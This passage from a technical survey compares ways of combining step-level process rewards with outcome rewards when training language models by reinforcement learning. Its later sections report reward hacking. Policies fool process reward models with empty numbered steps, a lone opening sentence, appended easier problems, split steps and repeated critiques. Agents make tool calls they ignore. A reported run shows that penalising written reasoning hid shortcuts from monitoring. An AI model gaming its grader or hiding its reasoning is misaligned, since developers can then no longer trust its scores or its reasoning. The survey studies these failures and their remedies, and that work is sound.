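The same cancellation happens with the gate when all four attempts are right. This is less dangerous, because every attempt that training reinforces has the right answer. But if the process scores are 0.81 and 0.80, dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference that is probably noise into advantages of +1 and −1. DM-PRM's lower limit on the standard deviation is one protection against this.

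Weighted sums are still used, as in *BoT-GRPO* (October 2026), which gives each token a weighted sum of a score for the whole output and a score for the part containing that token. For mathematics, it sets the score of every step after the first error to zero by default, so a long continuation of a mistake gets no process reward. Sound steps before the error still count when the answer is wrong.

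### Verma's search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a detailed account of a sum that failed. The book describes one author's training runs on one or a few GPUs, including a four-billion-parameter agent that answers questions with a search engine. Its reward had five parts:

- **Correctness:** the F1 score between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer.
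- **Grounding:** a reward if the words of the answer appear in the retrieved passages.
- **Cost:** a penalty for the number of tool calls.
- **Redundancy:** a penalty for repeated or very similar queries.
- **Action validity:** a penalty for malformed calls.

Verma first combined the rewards in a weighted sum. At step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggested that the limit was not the cause.

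Verma's explanation is that each part of the sum counted whether or not the answer was right, so the policy collected the parts that were easier to earn. The text describes the agent as searching a lot, but according to the log it was making only about one query per question by step 1,000. That would also fit the explanation, because an agent that searched once and copied its answer from the results would score well on grounding and cost, even if the question needed three searches.

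The replacement put everything except correctness behind a smooth gate:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,\big[w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M\big]$$

Here $F$ is the F1 score, $G$ the grounding reward, and $C$, $D$ and $M$ the penalties for cost, redundancy and malformed calls. The gate $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Since $\sigma(F)$ only ranges from 0.5 to 0.73, the gate is nearly proportional to F1, and most of its smoothness comes from F1 rather than the sigmoid.

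The practical benefit of this form is that a partly right answer earns part of the process reward, so the process terms can still distinguish between rollouts when few answers are perfect. One of Verma's arguments for it is that it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need that because it uses only the reward's value to compute the advantage.

According to Verma, the reward hacking stopped after this change. The book also lists ablations, which are runs with one element removed or altered, and says which of them finished:

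| Change | State of the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | Stopped at about step 600 | Collapsed, with many needless searches |
| Plain sum, no gate | Completed | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| No Clip-Cov, a method for controlling entropy | Completed | Survived, but fluctuated and got worse at multi-step questions |
| Constant gate | Completed | Worst of these four |
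| No grounding reward | Ran out of memory at about step 618 | Suggests that grounding matters |
| No cost penalty | Paused at about step 250 | No conclusion |
| No redundancy penalty | Not yet run | None |

The collapse with correctness alone is a reason not to drop the process terms altogether. Verma suggests that a single signal is more likely to go flat than several different signals are to go flat at the same time. The result for the constant gate is harder to interpret. If the constant multiplies the process terms, the reward is still a weighted sum, so its difference from the plain sum must come from the changed weights or from chance.

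These results may well be due to chance, because they come from single runs by one author. Verma calculates that showing a five-point difference between two designs takes about 16 runs of each. The measurements are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the best checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, a discrepancy Verma has not resolved. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall under the linear sum.

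The gated agent also scored lower than a three-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, averaging 28.2% on six benchmarks compared with 33.9%, although Search-R1 trained with batches about eight times as large. The runs are useful mainly for showing how adding the step and outcome rewards can fail, and much less useful for estimating how much a gate helps.

Another drawback of Verma's gate is that it removes the penalties along with the rewards when F1 is 0, so a wrong answer after ten malformed calls gets the same reward as a wrong answer after three sensible searches. The penalties count most on right answers. If the expression in brackets falls below about −1.37, a perfect answer gets a negative reward and ranks below a wrong one.

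In a later chapter on multi-step tool tasks, Verma recommends keeping efficiency rewards inside the gate and penalties for invalid calls, unsafe actions and loops outside it, so that the penalties apply to every rollout.

### Hard gates and separate normalisation

A hard gate opens only for a fully correct result. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, used one to train a seven-billion-parameter coding model with the reward

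$$R = R_f + R_o + R_o R_t$$

$R_f$ is 1 if the output has the right format, and $R_o$ is 1 if the program passes every test. $R_t$, between 0 and 1, comes from a reward model that scores the reasoning written before the program. To train that model, the team had a larger model write reasoning for a problem, then an improved version and a deliberately worse one, and formed preference pairs from these versions.

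The average of nine coding scores was 57.4% with the gated reward and 54.9% without the reasoning score. The largest gains were on easy and medium problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, while the score on its hard problems didn't change. In mathematics, the average over three benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, mostly because the model solved two more of the 30 AIME problems.

The team later compared the hard gate with plain addition and with a soft gate, which multiplies the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. Over the first 500 training steps, both alternatives did worse than the hard gate, and addition did worst. With addition, the reasoning score nearly reached its maximum within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated.

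Partial credit means different things in the two tasks, so this does not necessarily conflict with Verma's preference for a smooth gate. If the reference answer is "Harry Truman", the correct answer "President Harry S. Truman" has an F1 of only 0.67, whereas a program that passes two-thirds of its tests is wrong. A smooth gate is therefore more appropriate where the outcome measure often undervalues good answers.

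A hard gate on the process reward still allows failures to score differently, because penalties for failure can be applied outside the gate. In another experiment, Posterior-GRPO tested an outcome reward of −0.3 for failed tests, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a program that did not compile. This graded reward alone reached 24.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.3% for the gated reasoning reward and 27.1% for the two together. These differences amount to only a few problems.

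Gating the reward still leaves the choice of how to normalise it. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) normalises the outcome over the whole group and the process score over the right answers only, then adds the two advantages. In the group of four, the outcome part is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The process part is +1 for the clean right answer and −1 for the messy right answer. The totals are +2, 0, −1 and −1, so the messy right answer gets no reinforcement.

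On OlympiadBench, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% with this method, 46.3% with outcome rewards alone and 46.7% with the product of the outcome and process scores. The method also beat the outcome-only baseline in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks. Under outcome rewards, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as more groups became all correct or all incorrect. With the process score, the model can also learn from the all-correct groups.

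Tan and colleagues say that the product does poorly partly because it gives almost no signal in groups with only right answers. But their formulas give the product and PAPO identical advantages in such a group, because every outcome is 1. PAPO's lead must therefore come from mixed groups, where the product's single normalisation makes process differences smaller relative to the difference between right and wrong. If the judge gives the two right attempts 1 and 0.5, their advantages under the product are 1.51 and 0.30, a gap of 1.2, compared with 2 under PAPO.

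Separate normalisation can also penalise minor flaws too heavily. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct, and the judge gives six of them 1 and the seventh 0.5 for a minor flaw. The seventh has an outcome advantage of +0.38 but a process advantage of −2.45. Its total of −2.07 is nearly as low as the wrong answer's −2.65. A smaller weight on the process advantage would prevent this.

Verma found that giving every reward part equal variance made the search agent worse. If five such parts vary independently, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the total reward. PAPO's reward has only two parts, and the process part cannot raise the reward for a wrong answer.

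### Scoring only successes or only failures

Two papers from 2026 on tool use make opposite choices. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, give a process reward only when the answer scores above zero:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is valid and } F = 0 \\ F + \alpha \max(r, 0) & \text{if the format is valid and } F > 0 \end{cases}$$

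$F$ is again the F1 score of the answer, $r$ is a reward model's score for the trajectory and $\alpha$ is a weight. The gate is meant to prevent a wrong line of reasoning from receiving positive reinforcement. The penalty for an invalid format stays outside the gate, which avoids one of the problems with Verma's design.

The reward model learned from pairs, each containing a poor trajectory and a version of it that a language model had repaired. The team's criteria for a good trajectory included a correct answer, short length, little repetition and no expressions of doubt such as "maybe".

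Some details of the reward are questionable. If the reference answer is "President Truman", the wrong answer "President Roosevelt" has an F1 of 0.5 and earns the full trajectory reward. The cut-off at $r = 0$ is arbitrary because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score would leave the loss unchanged but change which trajectories earn a reward.

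Without the trajectory reward, the average over four benchmarks fell from 34.95% to 28.97%. Five of those six points come from AIME 2024, where the model solved one problem instead of seven. The other three benchmarks changed by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a June paper on a 35-billion-parameter agent, uses process scores only for failed tool-use rollouts. A language model checks each rollout against a list of requirements, and the process score is the share that the rollout meets. The advantage is

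$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,A_i^{\text{proc}} \;\;\text{if rollout } i \text{ failed}, \qquad A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} \;\;\text{if it succeeded}$$

The algorithm normalises the process reward over failed rollouts only. According to the paper, a successful rollout already meets every requirement, so a process reward would count the same achievement twice. Failed rollouts differ in how close they came to success. If a user wants a flight and a hotel, an agent that books only the flight has done better than one that books neither.

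In the group of four, both successes get +1, the better failure gets −0.5 and the worse one gets −1.5. If all four attempts fail, the two better ones get +0.5 and the others get −0.5. The weight still affects these advantages because the algorithm applies it after normalising. But a failure can get a positive advantage even when another rollout succeeds. Suppose seven of eight rollouts fail, and one of the seven comes much closer than the other six, which all score the same. The closest failure then gets a total advantage of −0.38 + 0.5 × 2.45, or about +0.85.

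The team used this method to train the model repeatedly on only 64 hard tasks, chosen because the model often came close to solving them. Scores on two agent benchmarks rose, from 32.5 to 82.5 on τ²-Bench and from 26.0 to 44.2 on VitaBench. But these gains include the effect of a round of SFT, and the official τ²-Bench score for the untrained model is 81.2, compared with the 32.5 that the team measured. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much the failure-only term helps.

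The two papers' process scores measure different things, so the papers disagree less than their formulas suggest. Gong's team scores how well the agent reached its answer, which can vary widely among correct answers. Rewarding the same qualities in failures might only teach the agent to be brief and confident when it is wrong. The score for the 35-billion-parameter agent measures how much of the task is done, so it is the same for every success and can only distinguish between failures.

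*SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores complete attempts to repair software on more than whether they succeed. Among failures, its score can favour the attempt that got closer to the faulty code, and among successes, the one with the more disciplined method.

### Choosing which rollouts to train on

Process scores can also decide which rollouts enter training without being part of the reward. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, call their version of this PROF, for process consistency filter. It works as follows:

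1. The policy writes more rollouts than training will use, and a program checks the answers.
2. A PRM scores every step. The average is the rollout's process score, with a deduction if the solution has only one step or too many.
3. The algorithm separates right answers from wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep, as close to equal numbers as possible.
4. It keeps the right answers with the highest process scores. From the wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest process scores.
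5. GRPO trains on the selected rollouts, using only their outcome rewards.

When PROF has six right and two wrong answers and must keep four, it keeps both wrong answers and the two right ones with the highest process scores. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The process score can remove a right answer from training, but it can't penalise one or reinforce a wrong answer. This limits the harm from inaccurate scores, though the policy still learns more from right answers that the PRM scores highly.

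The averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Base model | GRPO | Weighted sum | PROF, wrong answers at random | PROF, wrong answers by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The weighted sum, which added the average PRM score to the outcome reward, did worse than GRPO on every model, and its responses grew longer and more repetitive. PROF beat GRPO each time when it selected wrong answers at random, but did slightly worse than GRPO on Llama when it selected them by score. The PRM came from the Qwen family, so it may have been less reliable on Llama's solutions. With a smaller, weaker PRM, the 7B model still reached 51.0% when PROF selected wrong answers at random.

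The worst variant of PROF ranked right and wrong answers together. Ye and colleagues point out that a wrong solution often has several correct steps, which raise its average score. This ranking therefore removes many more wrong answers than right ones, or the reverse, depending on how the PRM's scores compare with the outcomes.

Filtering also improved the reasoning. Ye and colleagues took test problems that both the GRPO and PROF versions of the 7B model had answered correctly, and estimated each step's chance of success from eight completions. The average was higher for PROF on all five benchmarks, by 9.2% to 37.4%, much more than the gain in accuracy. Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of GRPO's correct answers and 6% of PROF's.

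The filter is imprecise. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the untrained 7B model's correct answers. Removing the half with the lowest process scores eliminated 65.9% of the flawed ones, whereas removing half at random would eliminate about 50%. The flawed share of the remaining correct answers would therefore fall only to about 18%.

Agent developers use filters as well. *SkillCoach* (2026) scores how well an agent chooses and applies stored skills, and selects trajectories by their average score. It keeps the verifier's result as a separate condition, because an agent can pass while using its skills badly.

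### Matching the method to the task

The success rate is a good guide to which method has something to teach. For a group with two clean and two messy attempts that all have the same outcome, the advantages are:

| Method | All four right | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | ±1 | ±1 |
| Gate on a right answer | ±1 | 0 |
| Process score on failures only, weight 0.5 | 0 | ±0.5 |
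| Filtering, as in PROF | 0 | 0 |

A gate suits tasks that the policy already solves fairly often, when the developer also wants sound reasoning or fewer tool calls. Filtering suits a noisy PRM and problems with mixed results, if there is enough compute to generate rollouts that training will discard. A plain sum is easiest to justify for small penalties that a program can check. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* uses a plain sum in its search training, with penalties for repeated queries and for searches beyond a free allowance.

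How much the process score adds also depends on how informative the outcome is. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested how much a judge's process score helps predict a hidden final result when the visible result and cost are already known. It measured this by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a random success above a random failure.

For a 4B agent, the visible information alone gave an AUC of 0.652, and adding the process score raised it by 0.110. For the 8B and 14B agents, the visible information alone gave 0.862 and 0.836, and the process score added only 0.020 and 0.012, neither clearly different from zero. There is less reason to give the process score a large weight if a test suite already shows whether the work is good.

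Step and outcome rewards are most difficult to combine on very hard tasks. A gate gives no signal when every answer is wrong, but process scores alone are a weak substitute for success. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long biology analyses, only 125 of 1,068 trajectories passed, while all but two had a process score above zero. Of the 106 trajectories in the top tenth by process score, only 47 passed.

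*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) found a similar pattern and warns that moderate differences between such scores are not calibrated measures of scientific quality. GRPO would still turn these differences into full-sized advantages, so a developer who ranks failures should apply a small weight after normalising. The ranking is more useful on tasks the policy nearly solves, where the remaining requirements are few and specific.

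The other option is to make some successes possible before requiring full success to open the gate. Verma suggests SFT on good examples, partial credit for the answer, or a curriculum that starts with easier problems. During that stage, the gate can open for verified progress, such as a form that contains the correct values. Once the policy sometimes finishes the task, the gate can open only for full success.

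## How rewards for visible process are gamed

A gate can stop a wrong answer from earning process reward, but the process score behind the gate may itself be wrong. The grader's input is text, and a policy can write text that resembles good work without doing the work. Here is an invented solution to the pencil problem:

1. Identify the known quantities.
2. Choose the correct operations.
3. Carry out each calculation carefully.
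4. Answer: 17

The first three steps contain neither errors nor calculations. Numbered steps like these are surface process, meaning visible features of good work that a policy can produce without doing the work. Other examples are long explanations, phrases such as "let us check", searches whose results the agent ignores, and citations that support nothing.

### Why training finds surface process

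A policy can learn to game a process reward without intending to deceive. GRPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the higher-scoring rollouts in a group, and surface features usually vary more between rollouts than soundness does. Suppose that on a hard problem the policy finds a sound solution once in 100 attempts and numbers its steps in one attempt out of four. A group of eight has an 8% chance of containing a sound solution, but a 90% chance of containing both numbered and unnumbered ones. If the grader scores numbered steps even slightly higher, nearly every group reinforces numbering. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that slight difference in score can produce as large an advantage as a big difference would.

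Graders can fail to notice when the substance is missing. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured how the scores of two open seven-billion-parameter PRMs changed. The average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
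| Add an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Both PRMs rightly ignored the rewording. But the Skywork PRM barely changed its scores when a solution included an unsupported assumption, and the Qwen PRM gave solutions almost the same score when there was no question to answer. The Qwen PRM usually penalised changed numbers and unsupported assumptions heavily, so Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning is too strong for that model. Still, a policy in training can game the reward if the grader overrates even one type of bad text.

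### Training on PRM scores alone

The same team then tested what a policy learns when a PRM provides the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME and tracked its accuracy, which did not affect the reward. One run used a smaller Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and took the last step's score as the reward. The other used the Qwen PRM, which identifies the first error, and took the lowest step score.

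| PRM | Reward | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One opening sentence |

The sentence was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It contains no mistake, so a PRM that checks for mistakes gives it the top score. When the reward is the lowest step score, adding more steps can lower the reward but never raise it. A PRM that estimates the chance of success would probably give the sentence a low score, because it brings the solution no closer. This may be why the policy had to write something more elaborate for the Skywork PRM.

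A rising reward with flat accuracy could still mean that the reasoning had improved without yet reaching right answers. To test this, the team took the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, they should have survived the rewording. The mean scores were:

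| Solutions | Mean PRM score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the solutions removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. That content was not necessarily sound, since accuracy stayed close to zero. It may include features that survive rewording, such as the number of steps or the choice of impressive but irrelevant methods. The comparison lacks a reworded version of the untrained model's solutions, which would show how much rewording lowers this PRM's scores in general. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, so a general effect probably explains little of the 0.169.

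A PRM whose scores don't depend on wording in ordinary solutions can still reward wording in text from a policy trained against it. A developer who tests the PRM only on ordinary solutions would miss this weakness.

The experiment is close to a worst case because a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost none of these problems, so training has few sound solutions to reinforce. The 2024 AIME also has only 30 problems. The stronger policy in *Stop Summation*, trained with only a PRM, became more accurate before it collapsed in a similar way. Checking answers for some of the problems prevented the collapse. *Reward Under Attack* recommends the same combination of process and outcome checks, and a trial training run with any PRM before relying on it, but tests neither recommendation.

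### Appended problems

A PRM that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can also be gamed. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against the generative PRMs described earlier, which end their output with a yes or no on whether the answer is correct. In the simplest version, this verdict was the only reward.

The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then add a different, easier problem with a correct solution. In one example, the task was to find how many minutes a walk takes, and the right answer was 204. The policy correctly calculated a walking speed of 2.5 kilometres per hour as an intermediate step, but gave 2.5 as its answer. It then correctly multiplied a two-number matrix by −½ and repeated the exercise. The PRM classified the response as correct and gave it a reward of 1.

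With the two PRMs that scored reasoning steps, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With a reward model that scored only the final answer, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. In all three cases, accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems fell to near zero.

The remedy was a format rule that a program can check. A response earned a reward only if it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With this rule and the PRM that writes rationales, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%. This is good evidence that the rule works, since the same kind of reward without it had destroyed the policy's accuracy. But a policy could still write a persuasive wrong solution in the permitted format.

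Agreement between solutions can mislead in a similar way. When several independent attempts give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right, so Rahman and colleagues also tried replacing the answer key with the most common answer among 16 rollouts. Training went about as well as with real answers at first, but it collapsed after 150 steps because the policy had learned to earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

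### Too many steps, or only one

The same experiments show how a policy responds when the reward depends on the number of steps. One formula gave 60% of the weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct:

$$R = 0.6\,y + 0.4\,\frac{k}{n}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of steps, and $k$ is the number marked correct. Suppose a failed solution has ten steps, two of them wrong. Its reward is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the policy splits the eight correct steps into 18 smaller ones, only two of the 20 steps are wrong, and the reward rises to 0.36. In a group where every rollout fails, that small difference may be the only one GRPO can reinforce.

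The policy did begin to split its steps. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The longer solution had separate steps for noting the need to understand the notation, introducing each number and simplifying each expression. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70, so in this example the extra steps wasted tokens without reducing accuracy. Across the benchmarks, however, this formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that the team tried.

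Another formula, selective advantage, was meant to avoid unfair credit. It kept positive advantages only for steps marked correct and negative advantages only for steps marked incorrect, and set the rest to zero. This reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM had trouble judging long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. The formula doesn't penalise unmarked errors in a failed solution, so longer solutions were penalised less for their mistakes.

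A formula that divided each step's score by the number of steps encouraged solutions with fewer steps. Each correct step in a ten-step solution earned 1/10, while a solution written as a single step could earn 1. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. The process reward model still tried to break it into parts, but usually marked the first part correct, which was enough for a positive score.

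Rahman and colleagues propose step penalties as the remedy for both problems. They do not define the penalty or report how much accuracy it adds, so the evidence for it is weak. The PROF filter described in the previous section used a similar deduction for solutions with only one step or too many steps. The allowed range of steps needs to suit the problem, since a limit of ten is generous for the problem about Mia's pencils but too strict for many competition problems.

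### Repeated critiques

Rewards for visible process can also go wrong when the policy judges other models' work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to compare two responses, write critiques and choose the better response. The choice has only two possible outcomes, so the model can guess right for a bad reason. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44.2% of a seven-billion-parameter judge's. These critiques included false objections and trivial ones that missed the main weakness.

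The team therefore looked for a way to reward sound critiques, and first tested possible graders on 49 examples they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels 49% of the time when it judged directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. The sample is small, but the large difference suggests that a plausible critique can mislead a grader that has no reference to compare it with.

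The model could still exploit this comparison. The team first measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. Extra points can never lower recall, so the model learned to write far too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. The team then replaced recall with the F1 score, which also falls when the model adds points that the human did not make. If the human made two points and the model makes twelve, including both of the human's, recall is 1 but F1 is 0.29. In the final design, the model received the process reward only if F1 exceeded 0.5, so this list would not earn it.

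In longer runs, the model also raised its score by writing identical critiques over and over. Its outputs became extremely long and the process reward kept rising, while the reward for choosing the better response declined. Wang and colleagues do not explain why repetition raised F1, but the scoring model may have counted each copy as a separate match. Suppose the model makes one of the human's two points and three irrelevant ones, for an F1 of 0.33. If it writes the matching point six times and the scoring model counts every copy, the apparent precision rises from 1/4 to 6/9 and F1 rises to 0.57, enough to earn the reward.

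The remedy was to change the scoring prompt so that the grader first checks for repeated arguments. The paper reports no experiment that tests this change on its own. A program could also remove exact copies before scoring, but it would miss slightly reworded copies.

The design also gave no process reward when the model chose the wrong response. Without this gate, the similarity to human critiques stopped improving later in training and sometimes declined. The gate had only a small effect on accuracy: the seven benchmark scores average 63.4% with it and 62.8% without it, although the paper's table gives the first average as 64.8%. The gate could not have prevented the repetition, because a model that chooses correctly can still get a higher reward by repeating itself.

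### Tool calls that the agent does not use

A tool call can be valid and successful without affecting anything the agent does next. Suppose the *Jaws* agent already knows from pretraining that Truman was president when Spielberg was born. It can make three sensible searches, ignore the results and answer from memory. If the reward is for well-formed calls and a right answer, the agent still gets the full reward, even with a gate. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The paper covers only search and other retrieval tools, because the effect of code or a calculator on the answer is easier to see.

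They describe two signs of the problem. The agent may come to rely on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls, whatever the question, or its reasoning and answers may stay the same when someone changes what the tools return. To check for the first sign, they measured how evenly the agent spread its calls over the available tools. DeepResearcher, an agent trained on format and correctness, spread its calls less evenly as training went on. This evidence is ambiguous, since an agent may also settle on one tool because it is the best. Changing the tools' results tests more directly whether the agent uses them.

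Their remedy makes the use of evidence part of the reward:

1. Every passage that a tool returns gets an identifier. Before its next reasoning step, the agent must declare whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages it relies on.
2. A program gives the step +1 if the declaration has the right form, is consistent and cites passages that exist. Otherwise the step gets −1.
3. For one step in each rollout, the training system changes the evidence and measures how the agent's probability of declaring it helpful responds.
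4. A judge scores how well the cited passages support the final answer.

The second item alone would again reward surface process, because the agent could cite passages at random. The third item is meant to prevent this. If the agent called the results helpful, the system replaces the cited passages with text on another topic, and the agent's reward is the resulting drop in the probability of "helpful". A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.6, but a drop from 0.9 to 0.88 gives only 0.02. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the system inserts a passage that seems relevant, and the reward increases with the resulting rise in the probability of "helpful".

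This test is harder to satisfy with empty citations, but it measures only whether the agent declares a passage helpful. An agent could learn to recognise when a passage is on topic, declare it helpful and still answer from memory. The inserted passages may also be false, so the test can reward the agent for trusting a false passage that fits the question. The judge in the fourth item partly addresses these problems by comparing the answer with the evidence. But if the agent remembers the right answer and cites a passage that contains it, the comparison doesn't show whether the agent relied on memory or on the passage.

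The final reward is the average of the citation score, the evidence test and a score for the answer. Early in training, the answer score depends mostly on whether the evidence supports the answer. As the policy gets more questions right, the weight shifts towards correctness. Because the parts are averaged and the answer doesn't have to be correct, a wrong answer can still get a substantial reward. Late in training, a wrong answer with perfect citations and 0.6 on the evidence test gets about 0.53. A right answer given from memory, without tool calls, gets about 0.33 if the evidence test counts as zero. That ranking makes sense for a research agent that must show its sources, but not for an assistant that should avoid unnecessary searches.

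Ma and colleagues compared their agent with a version of DeepResearcher trained on the same tools with the usual rewards. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the results were:

| Agent | Correct according to a judge | Word overlap with the reference answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, web tools only | 61.8% | 53.9 |
| DeepResearcher, all tools | 60.2% | 52.6 |
| Proof-of-Use, fine-tuning only | 41.9% | 35.5 |
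| Proof-of-Use, full training | 67.4% | 57.2 |

With the same tools, the lead is 7.2 points by the judge's score and 4.6 by word overlap. The word-overlap figure is safer to rely on, because the training reward also included a judge's rating of the answer. Fine-tuning on examples of the citation format did badly by itself, so the format alone does not explain the gain.

The team also tested whether adding a useless tool would distract the agents on two sets of biomedical questions. DeepResearcher's scores fell from 38.9 to 31.8 on one set and from 42.1 to 37.6 on the other. The Proof-of-Use agent's scores fell only from 45.6 to 43.9 and from 48.7 to 48.3, which suggests that it chose its tools more carefully. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result, which is more direct support for the evidence test. Without the judge's score for supported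 answers, training was unstable and often collapsed.

### A reward for line counts that did not lead to simple padding

A crude reward for visible process sometimes works. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions as short programs. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with each function for 500 steps on grade-school problems. Every run also included three fixed rewards, two for format and one for the right answer.

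The best single function by their main measure counted the lines in the model's reasoning. It gave 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two and 1 for one, regardless of what they contained. Accuracy was 64.9% with this reward, versus 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone. The team had ranked the 50 functions on the same test problems, so the best result is probably somewhat inflated, but the gap is large.

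Such a reward is an obvious target for padding, so they audited the trained model's solutions:

| Solutions | Average lines of reasoning | Share of lines with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.47 | 63% |
| Incorrect | 5.51 | 51% |

Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the model was not filling its reasoning with empty lines, because correct solutions had more lines and more arithmetic than incorrect ones. The audit therefore gives no evidence of the simplest form of padding, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out subtler forms. A model could add the same two useless lines to every solution without changing the difference between correct and incorrect ones. Counting lines before training, or after training on the fixed rewards alone, would have helped to detect this.

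The cap on the reward probably also limited the damage. The reward stops rising at three lines, and half the trained model's solutions had at least six. Once every rollout in a group has at least three lines, they all get the same 3 points, so the line count no longer affects the advantages. A reward that rose with every line would keep encouraging more lines. The short training and the reward for right answers may also have helped.

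Other functions in the same search show that a simple rule can sharply reduce accuracy, even when the reward also includes correctness. One gave 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters and −1 otherwise. The model learned to cut its working short, and accuracy fell to 9.4%. Another gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning and fewer points for longer correct solutions. The model came to write almost no reasoning before an arbitrary number, and its accuracy was 3.0%.

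The team attributes these failures to the lack of a correctness gate, but the function that rewarded brevity did require a correct answer. The model may have learned to be brief on problems it could solve in a few words, then written just as little on problems that needed more. A gate limits the process reward to correct answers, but it does not prevent the model from carrying the habit over to problems where it doesn't help.

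### Penalties on written reasoning

Penalising a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning can remove the words without removing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty applied to the model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, open discussion stayed about the same. The penalised run was not part of any production model, but it gives developers a reason to leave such reasoning out of the reward and use it only for monitoring.

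### Checking the reward against held-out results

The most general safeguard is to measure success in a way that does not affect the reward. In the runs on AIME problems and the runs with appended solutions, the reward approached its maximum while accuracy stayed near zero or collapsed. Some of these failures developed within 100 training steps, so the checks need to be frequent. They also need to use problems outside the training set and an answer key or another grader that the policy has not trained against. Held-out accuracy shows when to stop training and which earlier version of the policy to keep, although it does not fix the reward.

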